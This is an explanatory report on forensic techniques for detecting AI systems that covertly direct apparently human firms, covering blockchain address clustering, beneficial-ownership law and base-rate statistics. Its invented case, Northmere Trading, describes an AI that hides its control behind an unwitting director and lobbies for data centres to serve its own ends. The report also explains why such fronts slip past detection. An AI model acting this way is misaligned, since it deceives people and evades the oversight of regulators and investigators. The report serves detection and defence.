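# Forensic techniques for revealing AI direction behind apparently human economic and political activity

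## What would it mean to find an AI behind a human front?

Forensic attribution means establishing who or what is behind an activity, not just noticing that the activity is suspicious. Police follow payments through chains of companies, election authorities look for the donors behind a campaign, and social media platforms look for the operators of fake accounts. These investigators have mostly assumed that they will find a person. More recently, legal scholars and AI safety researchers have considered the possibility of finding an AI system that earns money, hires people and campaigns for its own ends through firms and accounts that appear to be run by humans.

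Northmere Trading, an invented company that buys and sells electricity contracts, illustrates what investigators would face. Its director has worked in the industry for twenty years, signs the accounts and controls the bank account. Eleven employees work from a rented office, and an affiliate pays two lobbyists to argue for cheaper power for data centres. The director believes she works for a private investor who prefers email, but the investor is actually an AI system that writes the emails, chooses the trades and sets the salaries. It also chose the lobbying aim, to get more data centres built, because it runs in them.

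Northmere is a front, meaning a firm, account, organisation or person that appears to act for itself while another party decides what it does. The AI is its controller, the party that decides. The director is a human intermediary, someone who acts for the controller, knowingly or not. Almost everything an outsider could check about Northmere is genuine, including its director, staff, trades and lobbying, and the only false appearance is that it makes its own decisions.

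### AI direction and AI assistance

An AI system directs an activity when it chooses the goals and makes the main decisions, and assists when it helps a person carry out theirs. Job titles are a poor guide to which is happening. *Algorithms as Legal Entities* recounts the case of VITAL, an algorithm that held a seat on a company's board, though its vote carried no real power and humans made the decisions. The paper also points out that if a company's own articles bound it to follow an algorithm, the human agents would be the formality. A better guide is whose choice stands when the person and the AI disagree, and which of them can change the other's instructions.

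The nearest real experiments come from Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up that put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent advertised for staff on LinkedIn, secured permits and sent the baristas their instructions over Slack. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that an AI manager at the lab's San Francisco shop recommended dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Both agents made many of the main decisions, but each still had a human principal, meaning a person or organisation that an AI acts for and that can still instruct or stop it. That principal was Andon Labs, which set the goals, supplied the money and could end the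 experiment.

AIs have so far been weak at earning their own living. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, tests whether AIs can invent and run real businesses. Three leading models each started five businesses, with bank accounts, debit cards and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money in that time. One, which sold funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. But the test lasted only about three days and its rules forbade cold outreach to customers, so it is weak evidence about what a less constrained AI could earn in a year.

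The legal idea of a company run by an algorithm is older than these experiments. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) starts from law professor Shawn Bayern's claim that anyone can give software the practical powers of a legal person by putting it in control of a limited liability company. The software could then own property, make contracts and spend money on political campaigns through the company. LoPucki counts an algorithm as in control only if it makes the company's decisions "without human participation" and its human creator can no longer modify it. Such a company could still hire people to open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court, so it might be nearly indistinguishable from one that humans run.

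Lawyers dispute whether the statutes allow this. Matthew Scherer, whose objection LoPucki cites, argued that a company with no members can exist only briefly under the relevant US laws. LoPucki also found Bayern's reading questionable, but accepted a version in which two companies own each other. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) answered a different objection, that courts would find some way to prevent the result. The dispute hardly matters for a front like Northmere, which has a human director and needs no novel legal form.

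To detect AI-run companies, LoPucki proposes that governments require every company to name its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. An AI-run company would then have to disclose that an AI controlled it or falsely name a human. Investigators could test whether the named person was plausible as the real controller, and LoPucki cites investigators' experience that front men usually confess when police confront them. But those front men knew they were fronting for someone. Northmere's director would have nothing to confess, because she would name the investor in good faith, and investigators would learn only that she had never met him.

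### Four findings that are easy to confuse

"There is an AI behind this firm" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *Automation*: software produced the text, the trades or the clicks. Statistical tests on writing, the timing of actions and invoices from AI suppliers all bear on this.
2. *Common control*: one party decides for several firms or accounts that present themselves as separate. The evidence has to be something unrelated parties seldom share, such as a source of funds, a device or a signatory.
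3. *AI direction with no human principal*: an AI makes the main decisions, and no person stands behind it who could instruct or stop it. This takes records of how the decisions came about, together with a search for a human principal thorough enough that it would probably have found one.
4. *Source*: the decisions came from a particular model or a particular developer's models. An investigator needs samples from known models for comparison, or the developer's own usage records.

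Proving any one of these does not prove the other three. A developer's records might prove that its model wrote Northmere's emails, but the customer who paid for the model could still be an ordinary, secretive investor.

When a retailer lets an AI set its prices, the automation is easy to establish, and the retailer may well advertise it. The AI makes thousands of consequential decisions a day, more than any manager does, but it is still assisting the managers, because they chose its objective and can switch it off. A test for common control could also wrongly flag the retailer. If five competitors license the same pricing software, their prices may move together as if they had a single hidden owner, even though they share only a supplier.

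A criminal who uses AI to run a dozen shell companies resembles Northmere much more closely. Investigators would correctly find automation and common control, and might identify the model too. But they would be wrong to conclude that an AI is in charge, since the criminal chose the goal and keeps the proceeds. From outside, the two cases differ mainly in whether investigators can find a human in control, and a failed search may only mean that the criminal hid well. This makes telling an AI acting alone from a person using AI the hardest attribution problem.

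When an AI pays an unwitting director, the tests can miss the AI instead. The director writes her own letters, so a text detector classifies them as human. She passes every identity check because she is who she claims to be. If the AI controls only one firm, there are no links between firms to discover. A standard screen could therefore clear Northmere on every count even if the most serious finding were true. An investigator would be left with the channel that carries her instructions and the money that pays her.

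### Why AI use is weak evidence

So many ordinary firms now use AI that finding it in a firm is weak evidence of who is in charge. More than half of US businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The estimate uses spending data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not resemble businesses in general, and excludes free tools. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

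The US Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey gives lower numbers. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts its results to October 2026: between 21% and 24% of employers with fewer than 50 staff had used AI in the previous two weeks, as had 40.7% of those with 250 or more. The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms answered yes in September 2025. It then asked about "any" business function, and by February 2026 the figure was around 30%. Adoption also varies by sector. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, put it at 50% to 60% last winter among very large firms in finance, information and professional services.

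The Census figures are the best guide to firms in general, because the survey samples all kinds of employers. Even by these figures, AI use is far too common to work as a sign of AI direction. A screen that flagged every firm using AI would flag more than a fifth of the firms that aren't directed by one.

AI use has grown even faster in politics. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks campaign advertising, had counted over $137 million spent on 220 partly AI-made campaign videos by 11 October 2026, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a total of $187 million. Over 70% of the videos in the October count carried no AI disclosure, so undisclosed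 AI adverts are now typical of human campaigns.

Most use of AI in political campaigns is out of public view. In a survey of 68 US campaign professionals, 87% used AI daily or several times a week, and 59% drafted copy with it (Greenwood, *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 2026). The sample is small and came from an online survey by newsletter writers and consultants, but it is hard to doubt that AI use is common among campaign professionals. Campaigns also use AI to exchange text messages with voters and sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). A few years ago, a lobbying group that answered thousands of people at once in fluent, patient prose would have looked very odd.

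### The base-rate problem

There may be better tests than "uses AI", but a second difficulty would remain, because AI fronts, if there are any, are probably rare. Suppose that a country has 10 million firms and 100 of them are AI fronts. The base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are what the investigator is looking for, is then one in 100,000. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of fronts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent firms, which is its false positive rate. Most of the techniques investigators have are less accurate than this.

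The test flags 90 of the 100 fronts, but it also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 innocent firms, or 99,999. Only about 1 in 1,100 flagged firms is therefore a front. If each flagged firm took one working day to check, one investigator would need about 400 years to check them all.

Combining tests helps a great deal if they are independent. This means that when one test wrongly flags an innocent firm, the others are no more likely to flag it too, and when one test catches a front, the others are no more likely to catch it. If investigators pursue only firms that all three tests flag, the catch rates multiply (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729) and so do the false positive rates (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million). That leaves about 73 fronts and about 10 innocent firms.

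| Rule for raising an alarm | Fronts flagged | Innocent firms flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| Two independent tests agree | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Three independent tests agree | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Three tests agree, with a shared cause of error | 73 | 25,000 | 0.3% |

Real tests are rarely independent, because the same innocent firms tend to trigger all of them. For example, a legitimate company might hand its correspondence, scheduling and purchasing to one AI supplier. Its letters would read like a model's, it would act at all hours, and it would behave like the supplier's other customers, so a text detector, a timing test and a coordination test could all flag it for the same underlying reason. The last row of the table shows the effect, assuming that 2% of innocent firms are of this kind, that each test flags half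 of them at random, and that no test flags any other innocent firms. Each test still has a false positive rate of 1%, but all three flag an eighth of these 200,000 firms. That produces 25,000 false alarms, compared with 10 if the tests were independent.

Dependence between the tests has much less effect on the number of fronts caught. However the three tests' misses overlap, between 70 and 90 of the 100 fronts will fail all three. The number of innocent firms that fail all three could be anything from zero to 99,999, and the tests' separate false positive rates cannot narrow that range. Narrowing it requires running the tests together on a large number of innocent firms. Shared training data can also make the tests dependent. Developers without enough confirmed AI fronts would have to calibrate on simulated ones, and tests built on the same simulations would inherit the same mistakes.

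Researchers often report a test's quality as an AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true case above a random innocent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing tests, but it can be badly misleading when targets are rare, because it averages over every alarm threshold, including those far too loose to use. If a test has an AUROC of 0.95 and scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it catches half the fronts at a 1% false positive rate. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 100 innocent firms in the whole country, it catches about three fronts.

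A much smaller share of the flagged firms are innocent when investigators test a short list of suspects instead of a whole population. If a tip or a bank's report narrows the field to 500 firms, 20 of them fronts, the original single test flags 18 fronts and about five innocent firms. Forensic techniques are therefore far more useful when something else has already raised suspicion. The 100 fronts in the whole-population example are an assumption. Nobody knows the real number, and if it is zero, every alarm is false.

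### The point of no return

A correct finding can also come too late, after the point of no return, when humans could no longer regain control even if they understood what had happened. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes loss of control as a state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the results. The point of no return is a stricter idea, because an operator can lose control of one system while courts, banks and governments can still freeze its accounts and shut down its computers. After the point of no return, nobody can do so. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, with AI systems exerting influence across social and economic life. If so, the point of no return may pass without any event to mark it, and the speed of detection matters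 as much as its accuracy.

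## Can blockchain records lead to an AI?

A controller that hires staff and rents computers has to pay for them, so its payments are an obvious place to start an investigation. Some may be made in cryptocurrency and recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read and no single party can rewrite. If the investor behind Northmere Trading sent the firm its capital in bitcoin, investigators could look up the payment without a warrant, even years later.

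An AI would have a practical reason to pay in bitcoin. A bank requires identity documents to open an account, whereas a bitcoin address needs only a private key, the secret number that signs its payments. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of AI systems that use blockchains, describes the key as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has it controls the money.

For each payment, the ledger records the amount, the time, a transaction number and the addresses that sent and received the money. It does not record who holds the keys, what the payment was for, or whether a person or a program signed it. Schwinger (2024), in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test*, quotes a US court's description of such transactions as "both uniquely anonymous and uniquely public".

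### How investigators group addresses

Anyone can create as many addresses as they like, and much wallet software creates new ones automatically. One party may therefore spread its payments over hundreds of addresses without meaning to. To link these payments, investigators use address clustering, which means grouping the addresses that one party probably controls.

The most important method is the common-input rule. A bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the payer needs the private key for each. If address A holds 1 bitcoin and address B holds 4, someone with both keys can send 5 bitcoins in one payment. Investigators who see that payment infer that one party controls A and B. If B later receives more money and is used with address C in another payment, they put A, B and C in one cluster, even though A and C have never appeared in the same payment. The original Bitcoin white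 paper noted the principle, but researchers usually credit Meiklejohn and colleagues (2013) with its use in tracing. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019), which cites them, calls the rule the safest and most effective for clustering.

The change-address rule is used to guess which address received a payer's change. A payer must spend the whole of any sum that an address has received, so the surplus comes back as change, often to a new address. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) gives the example of a payer who owes 0.25 bitcoin and has an address holding 1. The payment sends 0.25 to the payee and 0.75 to a new address that also belongs to the payer. An outsider sees two receiving addresses and has to guess which one is the payer's. One common clue is that the change address is new to the ledger while the payee's address has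 a history.

But payees often use new addresses too, and a wrong guess puts the payer and the payee in the same cluster. In an investigation of fronts, this mistake could make a supplier or an employee look like part of the controller. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) found that many studies skip change addresses, and that it is still hard to tell how well the rule works in practice.

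A cluster is anonymous until someone tags one of its addresses, which means linking it to a known party. Police can do this by buying something from a service and noting which address receives the payment. Tags also come from leaked data, court documents, and addresses shared by exchanges, the companies that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. A tag on one address applies to the whole cluster, so a purchase of a few dollars can identify thousands of addresses.

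The common-input rule fails when strangers sign a payment together. Some people do this deliberately through CoinJoin, a method that combines several people's payments in one transaction. If the owner of A, B and C joins a stranger who owns X, Y and Z in a transaction that spends from C and X, the rule puts all six addresses in one cluster. *Full Bitcoin Blockchain Data Made Easy* (2021) points out that such an error also corrupts clusters that were correct before. One bad link creates nine false pairs when there are three addresses on each side, and five million when there are 1,000 on one side and 5,000 on the other.

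Analysts can leave out transactions that look like CoinJoins, but they are unlikely to recognise every one. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) found "superclusters" on another ledger, Cardano, and concluded that false links had probably created them. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* warns that wrong clusters can lead to false convictions.

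### How often clustering is right

To test a clustering rule, researchers need a list of addresses known to belong together, and owners rarely publish one. Nick (2015) obtained such lists through a flaw in BitcoinJ, a type of wallet software, that exposed the addresses of 37,585 wallets. The common-input rule found 68.59% of a wallet's addresses on average, according to *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018).

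That number depends on how people behave. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) attributed the rule's success partly to users who reuse addresses and who combine them in a payment unnecessarily. A controller without those habits would expose much less of its wallet. The 68.59% also measures only missed addresses, not how many strangers' addresses the rule would wrongly add.

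*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) reports a more realistic test of Chainalysis, the market leader in blockchain tracing. It compared the company's attributions with the addresses actually used by three criminal services that police had seized (the mixer BestMixer and the darknet markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market). The attributions were between 24.54% and 94.85% accurate as a lower bound, with fewer than 0.5% false positives. So when Chainalysis ties an address to one of these services, it is nearly always right, but it can miss most of a service's addresses.

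These services were open to the public, so police could tag their addresses by becoming customers. Northmere's investor sells nothing and may use only a few addresses. Coverage would probably be worse for such a wallet than for a darknet market, although nobody has measured it.

Attribution can also come late. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, mostly because the company had identified more of the addresses involved. A year's delay is tolerable for annual crime statistics, but it could be far too long for investigators trying to act before a point of no return.

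### The dispute over error rates

The fullest courtroom test of clustering is *United States v. Sterlingov*. Prosecutors charged Roman Sterlingov with running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer (a service that pools customers' coins to hide where they came from). An FBI analyst and a Chainalysis employee testified about results from Chainalysis's tracing software, Reactor, which had linked hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions to Bitcoin Fog.

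Reactor relied on the common-input rule and two other methods. One looks for technical quirks that a large service's payments share, such as the size of the data in each transaction or the setting for the earliest time the network may accept it. The other uses outside information such as leaks and court documents. Fortune (2024) reported that the defence's expert, Jonelle Still of the rival tracing firm CipherTrace, called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and objected that no standards body oversees the industry. She accepted that the common-input rule was highly reliable but considered the method based on technical quirks "error-prone".

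The defence had a good point about error rates, because Chainalysis did not record how often Reactor was wrong. Judge Randolph Moss nevertheless admitted the evidence in February 2024, finding that the software "easily clears the threshold for reliability". According to Schwinger, Moss relied partly on test payments that the FBI had made to Bitcoin Fog. Agents had traced five of the mixer's addresses by hand, and Reactor had identified four of them. A government expert also testified that she knew of no false positives.

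This is weak evidence of the software's accuracy. Four out of five is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, and it doesn't measure false positives. An expert who has never heard of a false positive can rule out only the mistakes that somebody discovered. But the judge had to decide whether a jury could hear the evidence, not how accurate the software was, and other firms' tools and the defence's own expert had largely reproduced its results. *Ghost Clusters*, which came out after the trial, supports the claim that false positives are rare, at least for the three services it covers.

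In this case, too, clustering showed which payments had passed through Bitcoin Fog, but tying the mixer to Sterlingov took other evidence. An FBI investigator had linked accounts by "IP overlap", or logins from the same internet addresses. When the appeal came up in May 2026, one judge repeatedly questioned the statistical basis for this method, according to index.vn. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable.

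Investigators who use technical quirks to search for AI fronts could mistake a shared supplier for common control, because firms whose AI agents run the same payment software may produce the same quirks.

### Mixers, bridges and the Bybit theft

On Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, an ordinary transfer has a single sender, so the common-input rule rarely applies. Investigators mostly follow money from account to account instead. They then have to decide how to treat an account that mixes stolen and clean money.

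Suppose that an account receives 10 stolen coins, then 90 clean ones, and then pays out 10. The "poison" rule treats all 10 as stolen, along with everything left in the account. "Haircut" spreads the taint evenly, so 1 of the 10 counts as stolen. "First in, first out" counts all 10 as stolen, and "last in, first out" counts none. The choice of rule is a convention, since coins in an account have no separate identities. He, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *CryptoFlowBench* that such rules can give substantially different traces from the same starting transaction.

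A mixer deliberately obscures which deposit funded which withdrawal. If 200 customers each deposit one coin and later withdraw one coin to a new address, an investigator using only the ledger has a 1-in-200 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. Timing and unusual amounts can improve the odds. A very large sum is harder to hide because few other customers move as much.

Bridges and swap services break the trail in another way, by taking payment on one blockchain and paying out a different currency on another. Investigators then have to match the two payments by amount, timing or the service's own records. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) describes the spread of services that do this without taking custody of the customer's money, which may mean that no company knows who the customer is. *UniDetect* (Miao, Shen and colleagues, 2026)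 cites industry figures indicating that nearly 20% of complex illicit cases now span more than ten blockchains.

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025 shows what tracing can achieve when a case draws wide attention. The thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, Ethereum's currency. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a week. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69% of the money was still traceable and about 28% had "gone dark". Less than 4% had been frozen.

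Investigators named a culprit within days and tracked most of the money for weeks, but stopped very little of it. They also had advantages they would lack with Northmere. Bybit knew at once that it had been robbed and which addresses the money had left. The FBI could compare the theft with years of earlier North Korean ones, but there is no record of past AI fronts to compare a new one with.

### What AI investigators can do

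Tracing the funds from a large theft by hand is slow. In the Bybit case alone, researchers have labelled 199,518 transfers as laundering. Two benchmarks from late 2026 test whether AI agents can take over this work.

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 cryptocurrency crimes from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million Ethereum transfers in total. In each case, the agent starts with between 1 and 93 known transfers. It can look up an account's payments, search by date or currency, and check for swaps and splits. It chooses which branches to follow and submits a list of the transfers it attributes to the crime. The researchers compared the lists with labels from two earlier studies.

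An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.8% precision (the share of submitted transfers that were correct) and 59.7% recall (the share of correct transfers that it submitted). These averages combine very different kinds of case.

| Case | Transfers labelled as laundering | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 65.3% |
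| ATO | 51 | 15.3% | 100% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 94.2% | 1.0% |

In the Bybit case the agent was rarely wrong, but it saw only 2.2% of the relevant transfers. The researchers had limited it to 50 rounds of queries. More rounds, or many agents working on separate branches, would probably help a lot. In the ATO case, by contrast, the agent found all the relevant transfers but also included 282 that the labels did not support. Some apparent omissions are harmless. In one case the agent saw 193 relevant transfers and left them out, but 192 of them had moved no money.

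The labels are a weaker standard than the seized data in *Ghost Clusters*. They come from researchers who traced the same money using public reports and known addresses, so a high score means that the agent agrees with those researchers. If they made a mistake, an agent would score higher by repeating it.

He and colleagues built *CryptoFlowBench* from 22 incidents to test the skills an investigation needs separately. Most of its 39,184 questions are about whether a particular transaction exists. The harder tasks require the agent to choose the next step, reconstruct a path over several steps, or find the suspicious part of a transaction network without a given starting point. They score paths by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1.

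The best agent scored 0.734 on paths when it had a starting address, compared with 0.432 for the best conventional method. It ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a small model with downloadable weights, so investigators don't need a frontier model for this kind of work. When the agent had to find the starting point itself, its score fell to 0.375. Also giving it a conventional fraud detector cut the score further, to 0.182, perhaps because the detector led it to accounts that looked suspicious in isolation.

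The drop in tracing costs matters more for AI fronts than for thefts. A theft gives investigators a victim, a date and an address to start from, but nobody reports that Northmere has an unusual investor. Cheap AI tracing would let investigators follow up many more leads than they can now, easing the workload from false alarms, but they would still have to find those leads some other way.

Some systems search without a lead. *UniDetect* uses a language model to summarise each account's transactions and classifies the account as fraudulent or normal. Miao and colleagues report that it found over 94.58% of fraudulent accounts on blockchains it had not trained on. But it looks for signs of fraud, such as bursts of transfers and dealings with mixers, so it would find little in the transactions of a front that buys electricity and pays salaries.

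### What a trace says about AI

AI systems already operate wallets openly. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorts blockchain agents by how much they decide. Conversational agents answer questions about a wallet, and instruction-following agents carry out commands such as swapping one currency for another. Goal-directed agents, which the paper calls largely experimental, pursue an aim such as maximising returns over many steps. Algithami's 2026 survey compares more than 20 systems, and its categories include agents that sign transactions autonomously and groups of agents that work together.

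Such wallets are hard to count from the ledger because a signature is valid whether a person or a program produced it. Owners can announce that an AI runs a wallet, but the announcement may be marketing, and an AI that wanted to stay hidden would not make one. The survey describes one feature that could help. Some newer wallets are programs on the blockchain, with rules about who may spend what. If those rules are public, investigators may be able to see that a second key can limit or override the first. That would be evidence that someone has authority over the agent, though another AI could hold the second key.

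Automation is easier to recognise than AI direction. Software almost certainly controls a wallet that trades at all hours or responds to other people's orders within seconds. The clearest examples are bots that read pending transactions and place their own ahead of them to profit from the price change, which no human could do by hand. But these bots are mostly ordinary trading programs run for human owners, and they were common before language models could manage a wallet.

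A detector of automated trading could also miss a wallet that an AI directs. Northmere's investor might make three payments a month, during office hours, because the business requires no more. That is far too few for a statistical test of timing. The AI could have spent the rest of the month deciding what the firm should do without creating any blockchain record.

Even a perfect trace of stolen funds can fail to show who moved them. The *AMLBench* agent reconstructed the Uranium Finance case best. At the trial in September 2026, prosecutors accused a Maryland cybersecurity consultant of taking about $53 million. His lawyer argued that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. The argument may be weak in that case, but following the money is different from identifying the person who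 moved it.

Investigators can identify the owner of a blockchain address only when some record outside the blockchain connects the address to a name. That record usually comes from an exchange, which asks customers for identity documents. After Sterlingov's trial, the U.S. Department of Justice said the evidence had shown that investigators can identify an address's owner "by analyzing the blockchain", but without an outside record, the trace ends at an address. BlockSec's *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own figures, because the company cannot always classify a flow any further once money enters an entity it has not labelled.

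Investigators could still learn a lot about Northmere from a trace. If the same wallet had funded six other firms that claimed to be independent, that would be good evidence of common control. If the wallet also paid for rented computers, the rental company might have records of what ran on them. And an exchange can freeze an account before anyone knows who is behind it. But the trail might lead to an exchange account in the name of a man who is paid monthly to keep it open and pass on whatever arrives. Investigators would then have found another human intermediary, and the ledger would not show who hired him.

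## Can bank and company records show who controls a firm?

Unlike blockchains, banks and company registers record names. To find out who controlled Northmere Trading, investigators could look up its directors and owners, ask its bank whose identities it had checked, and compare the answers with records on other firms. These methods have exposed many human controllers, but they work less well if the controller isn't a person.

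### How investigators look behind a company

Investigators usually start with the company register, which lists a firm's directors, its official address and often its shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, they look up that company's owners, and carry on until they reach people. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) sets out the EU's new test for a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who holds at least 25% of a firm, directly or through other companies. Investigators calculate an indirect holding by multiplying the percentages along the chain. Someone who owns 60% of a company that owns 50% of Northmere holds 30% of Northmere, and so is a beneficial owner.

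A person can also qualify without owning any shares, by having the "effective ability to impose one’s will" on a company's important decisions. Under the new EU rules, firms and banks have to look for such a person even if they have already found a large shareholder. This matters for fronts, whose controllers may own nothing on paper. But control without shares often leaves no public record, since it may rest on a loan agreement, a family tie or a director's habit of following emailed instructions.

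Before opening an account, an EU bank must identify the firm's beneficial owners, take reasonable steps to verify their identities, and understand how the firm is owned and controlled. If the bank concludes that the ownership register is wrong, it asks the customer to correct the entry within 14 days. It can also ask riskier customers where their owners' money came from.

Once the account is open, software flags unusual payments, such as large sums that pass straight through. Bank staff review these alerts and send the worrying ones to the authorities as suspicious activity reports, generally without telling the customer. A single report rarely proves much, but investigators can search thousands of them for a name or an account that appears repeatedly.

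Graph methods combine these records. Analysts first decide which records refer to the same person, since two directors called John Smith may be different people. They then draw each firm, person, address, phone number and bank account as a point, and each connection as a line, giving rarer links more weight. If 10,000 companies share an address, as clients of a company-formation agent often do, it links almost 50 million pairs of firms, nearly all of them unrelated. A private home shared by three companies links only three pairs, all worth checking. Software then searches for groups of firms with several rare links between them.

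As with address clustering, one wrong match can merge two innocent groups. There may also be few rare links to find. If each of a controller's firms had its own director, office and bank, the only such link might be the account that funded them all.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has largely stopped collecting ownership information about its own companies. The 2021 Corporate Transparency Act required most small firms to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, but FinCEN exempted US companies in March 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule in August 2026 making the exemption permanent, and said the agency would delete what US persons had already reported. Foreign companies registered in the country must still report their foreign owners.

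The law firm Butler Snow's commentary *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that the exemption is not necessarily the end of the Act for domestic firms. For now, if Northmere were incorporated in Delaware, it would not have to tell FinCEN who owned it. Banks can still ask, so their files matter more than before.

The EU is requiring better information about who owns companies but letting fewer people see it. Its new regulation applies from July 2027, and until then member states rely on older rules with a similar ownership test. The EU's top court ended unrestricted public access to the ownership registers in 2022. A newer directive opens them to people with a "legitimate interest", which it presumes for journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*.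 Member states had until July 2026 to put this into national law. Estonia limited access to authorised users that month, according to its e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*. The police can still see the data, so the limits mostly affect outsiders who might have noticed a problem before the police did.

Britain keeps its register open to the public and has begun checking the identities of the people on it. Companies House (2025), which runs the register, made verification compulsory for new directors from 18 November 2025. Existing directors and "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, had a year to comply. Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*, reports that only 55% of directors and 42% of significant controllers had confirmed their verification by the end of June 2026, less than five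 months before the deadline. Miller (2025), in *Company directors to provide identity verification from November*, lists some harder cases that the government left for later, including companies that serve as directors of other companies.

Identity verification is a good defence against invented directors and stolen names, but Northmere has neither.

### The missing natural person

The EU's definition of control fits Northmere's AI almost perfectly, since the AI can impose its will on every important decision. But Better Regulation's *Article 51 Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities* (2024) limits beneficial owners to "natural persons", so an AI can't be one. If the director holds the shares in her own name, she meets the ownership test. A bank that verified her passport and recorded her as the owner would have followed the usual procedure without identifying the AI that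 controls the firm.

The checks do make it harder for an AI to hide its control of a firm. If the director names her investor as the owner, the bank has to verify his identity, and he has no passport. The AI therefore needs at least one real person with documents to be named as the owner. That rules out the simplest fronts and gives investigators someone to question.

EU law also covers firms that cannot identify a beneficial owner. A firm that has exhausted every possible means keeps a record of its search. Its bank records that it found no beneficial owner and verifies the identities of the senior managers instead. If that check might alert the customer to the bank's doubts, the bank has to skip it and record the steps it took. The European Union's *Article 10 Central beneficial ownership registers* (2024) requires the central register to also hold the firm's statement that it could not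 identify an owner.

Searching for AI-run firms among companies with no identifiable owner would turn up plenty of ordinary companies. One with five equal shareholders, for example, may have nobody who reaches the 25% ownership threshold. The AI-run firms it found would mostly be ones that nobody had tried to disguise, because an AI that wanted to stay hidden would make sure its firm named somebody as owner.

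Banks could learn more about who controls a firm by asking who instructs its director, how the instructions arrive, and whether anyone at the firm has met the person who sends them. Northmere's director could answer truthfully, and her answers would be odd enough to follow up. But directors of many small firms with a distant investor would give similar answers, so the answers could prompt an inquiry but not settle it.

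### North Korea's remote workers

The closest tested parallel involves human workers but has the structure of a front. North Korea places thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at Western firms. An employer may believe it has hired an American programmer when the work is done from abroad, often by a North Korean using the American's identity. Most of the pay goes to the North Korean government, 85% to 90% according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

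The scheme depends on facilitators, people who supply identities, addresses and internet connections. One facilitator, Christina Chapman, ran a "laptop farm" at her home in Arizona. Employers shipped work laptops to her, believing their new employee lived there. She installed remote-access software so the real workers could log in from overseas, and filled out identity forms for them, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Breached.company's *When 110 Milliseconds Exposed a Nation-State Operation*, her operation reached over 300 companies.

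The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes three shell companies used by Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang. The companies had bank accounts but no employees or operations, and they made remote IT workers look as if they belonged to real US businesses. Employers paid millions of dollars into the accounts, and much of that money then went abroad.

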